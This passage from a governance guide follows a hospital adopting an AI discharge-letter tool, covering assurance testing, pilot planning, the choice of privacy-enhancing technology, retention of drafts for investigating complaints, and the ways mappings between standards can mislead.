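
#### Assurance

Assurance means having good reason to believe the controls work. The hospital should look for evidence in the running system, because written policies can be misleading. Borovits and colleagues cite a large analysis of mobile apps that found widespread differences between the apps' code and their stated policies.

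The hospital tries the redesigned tool on 300 letters and finds no wrong medicines. This does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n letters is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but at 100 letters a day even a 0.9% rate would mean nearly one wrong draft daily, so doctors still have to check the medicines. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 letters without an error.

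People can also check a system's work less carefully as they come to trust it. The hospital could occasionally add a known mistake to a draft during training sessions and measure how many doctors notice it. It should use invented patients so that a missed mistake cannot affect a real one.

#### Plan

The plan gives every gap an owner and a date. The head of purchasing negotiates the notice period, the security team writes the new incident scenario, and the privacy team checks which notes leave the hospital. One ward then pilots the tool for 30 days, using it for about ten letters a day. The medical director can stop the pilot at any time and must stop it if a wrong medicine reaches a patient.

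The hospital should repeat the relevant tests after any change to the model, the prompt or the software that selects notes. It should also run new tests for any new type of document, such as scanned handwriting.

### Choosing a privacy-enhancing technology

Even though patient records are sensitive, a hospital should describe the threat before deciding whether to use a privacy-enhancing technology (PET). It should specify who might learn what, from which data, and at which point.

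The *Privacy Enhancing Technology Adoption Guide*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), shows how a small difference in what organisations need can change which technology suits them. If two organisations can put their data into one protected environment, the guide favours confidential computing, partly because secure multi-party computation would probably cost more. If each must keep its data on its own machines, the guide favours secure multi-party computation.

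The hospital already plans to send notes to the vendor but does not want the vendor's staff to read them, so confidential computing is the better choice. An earlier draft, IMDA's *Privacy Enhancing Technology*, lists private processing of questions to language models among the uses of confidential computing. Its checklist advises organisations to map their data flows and remove unnecessary fields before using a privacy-enhancing technology.

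The hospital goes through its threats one at a time:

| Threat | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's staff read notes while the model is using them | Confidential computing | The notes have to reach the vendor's servers, but staff there do not need to see them |
| The vendor's engineers see real patients while testing the software | Synthetic data | Invented records are enough to find most software faults |
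| Old psychiatric notes reach the vendor | No PET | Software can leave them out |
| Someone extracts the hospital's patient data from the trained model | No PET | The vendor does not train on this data |
| A curious employee opens a celebrity's letter | No PET | Access limits and log reviews deal with this directly |

Differential privacy would be a poor choice for these letters. It protects the people in a model's training data, and the hospital's patients are not in that data. Adding noise to the notes themselves could change a dose. If the vendor later asked to train on the letters, the hospital would have to reconsider.

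The hospital could also run the model on its own servers. The vendor would then receive no notes, so the hospital would not need confidential computing to keep them from the vendor. But it would have to buy suitable hardware and employ people to maintain it, so a small hospital might be safer with a well-run outside service.

IMDA's online Discovery Tool finds suitable case studies based on the purpose of sharing data, the industry and the specific use. None of these inputs identifies the attacker, so two hospitals facing different threats could get the same suggestions. The tool also presents examples of PETs that organisations have tried, so it is less useful for finding out that no PET is needed. The guide does state that PETs are not a standalone solution.

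IMDA's page on its trial programme, *Privacy Enhancing Technology Sandboxes*, describes the guide as a living document. In July 2026, Singapore added new trials involving Singapore General Hospital and Ant International, and a guide to federated learning, according to MLex's *Singapore launches new privacy-enhancing technology guides, expands PET Sandbox* (2026).

### Resolving a conflict over drafts

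Confidential computing prevents the vendor from keeping readable copies of the notes and drafts. The hospital's retention rule would delete its copies after seven days. If a patient complains three months later that their letter did not mention a needed blood test, the hospital will have the signed letter but will not be able to tell whether the model left out the test or the doctor deleted it.

A log without the text could meet EN 304 223, but it would not be enough to investigate this complaint, so the hospital's rule to investigate harm conflicts with its rule to limit copies of patient data. In the mapping style that Scarfone and colleagues propose for supporting and contradictory items, these two rules are "contrary".

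The hospital considers three options.

The vendor could keep all the notes and drafts for six months. This would make investigations easy, but the vendor would hold readable text from about 18,000 letters at any time. It would also defeat the purpose of confidential computing.

The hospital could delete all drafts after seven days. This would protect privacy best, but most complaints would arrive after the drafts were gone. The hospital might also fail to notice that the model often leaves out the same kind of test.

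The hospital could keep the drafts itself without making another copy of the notes, because its patient record system already saves every version of each note. The log needs only a list of the notes and their version numbers, the versions of the model and prompt, and a hash of everything sent to the model. An investigator can reassemble the same notes and recalculate the hash. If it matches, the investigator knows exactly what the model received and can compare it with the saved draft and the signed letter.

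The hospital chooses this option and then has to decide how long to keep the drafts. In its records, 95% of past complaints about discharge letters arrived within 12 months, so it keeps drafts for that long. Keeping them for ten years would cover a few more complaints but expose ten times as many drafts to an intruder.

A patient may ask the hospital to erase a draft while a complaint about it is still open. The GDPR has an exception for data needed for legal claims. If that applies, the hospital keeps the draft until the case ends and lets only the investigators open it. Otherwise, it deletes the draft within a month. Borovits and colleagues found little evidence on how well organisations handle such conflicts, so the hospital should test the procedure with an invented patient before a real case arises.

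The hospital adds the decision to its risk treatment plan:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Investigating wrong letters requires drafts that the seven-day rule would delete |
| Decision | The hospital keeps drafts for 12 months, and the vendor keeps no text |
| Change to existing rules | The retention schedule gets a separate entry for AI drafts |
| Access | Only the patient safety team can open a saved draft, and the system logs each time someone does |
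| Exception | Drafts needed for an open complaint or legal claim stay until it ends |
| Rejected options | Storage by the vendor, because it exposes too much data; deletion after seven days, because most complaints arrive later |
| Evidence | A monthly test that rebuilds one input and checks its hash, and a search for drafts older than 12 months |
| Remaining risk | About 36,500 drafts are in storage at any time, and 5% of complaints may come too late |
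| Approval | The medical director accepts the risk after advice from the data protection officer |
| Review | After a year, a serious incident or a change of vendor |

Other hospitals face a risk too, because a vendor that keeps no text may not notice an attack spreading between its customers. The contract should require the vendor to pass on warnings from its customers without identifying patients.

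### How mappings mislead

#### Similar words

Two items can share an important word but require different work. One outcome in NIST's framework includes identifying AI incidents, and the framework's crosswalk links it to several items in ISO/IEC 42001, including one on communicating incidents. A hospital could have an excellent procedure for telling patients about wrong letters but no way of finding those letters.

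The hospital's existing rules may also define "incident" more narrowly. If its security team counts only lost, altered or unavailable data as incidents, a misleading letter may never trigger the incident procedure.

#### Different scope

The hospital's access rule covers its own staff and servers but not the vendor's administrators, who maintain the servers that run the model. A mapping might therefore correctly show a superset for the hospital's part of the system but give a false impression of the whole system.

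Time can be part of the scope too. The hospital tests every change before release, but the vendor's model may change between the hospital's releases. Each row should list the organisation, system and life-cycle stage it covers.

#### "Should" matched to "shall"

A mapping by subject may not show whether an item is compulsory. Most of the ISO/IEC 42001 items in NIST's crosswalk come from Annex B, which contains implementation guidance. The hospital may have a good reason to depart from that guidance, but it needs a much better reason to ignore a requirement.

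The hospital could spend money on measures that do little for discharge letters if it treated every "should" as a "shall", and it could fail an audit if it treated a "shall" as advice. An extra column for "requirement" or "guidance" would prevent both mistakes.

#### Outdated editions

Official mappings can stay out of date for years after a standard changes. ISO/IEC TS 27103 shows how to use ISO and IEC standards within a cybersecurity framework. The February 2026 edition, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), replaced one from 2018, and its main change was to match the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002. For about four years, anyone using the old mapping had to work out the new control numbers themselves.

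The new text is already partly out of date because it cites the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, which SC 27 replaced in July 2026. This probably matters little to most readers, but a changed definition could alter a match even if the wording of the mapped items stays the same.

#### Chains and percentages

Two overlaps do not establish a third. The hospital's rule may overlap with an item in ISO/IEC 27001, and that item with one in ISO/IEC 42001, even though the rule and the ISO/IEC 42001 item have nothing in common. For example, if A contains 1 and 2, B contains 2 and 3, and C contains 3 and 4, then A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, but A and C share nothing. Software that combines mappings might still link the hospital's rule directly to ISO/IEC 42001. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that relations carry the same meaning from one pair to the next.

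Percentages can be just as misleading. Seven of the hospital's eight requirements have some match, so a compliance program could report that it has covered 88% of the work. Only two (25%), on access and incident response, fully cover the matching AI provision, and even those have gaps in practice. Neither percentage shows which gap could hurt a patient.

The hospital should record the edition and date of both documents in every row, along with the name of the person who compared them. It should recheck the erasure row as soon as ISO/IEC 27091 is published, because the current entry relies on public descriptions of a draft.
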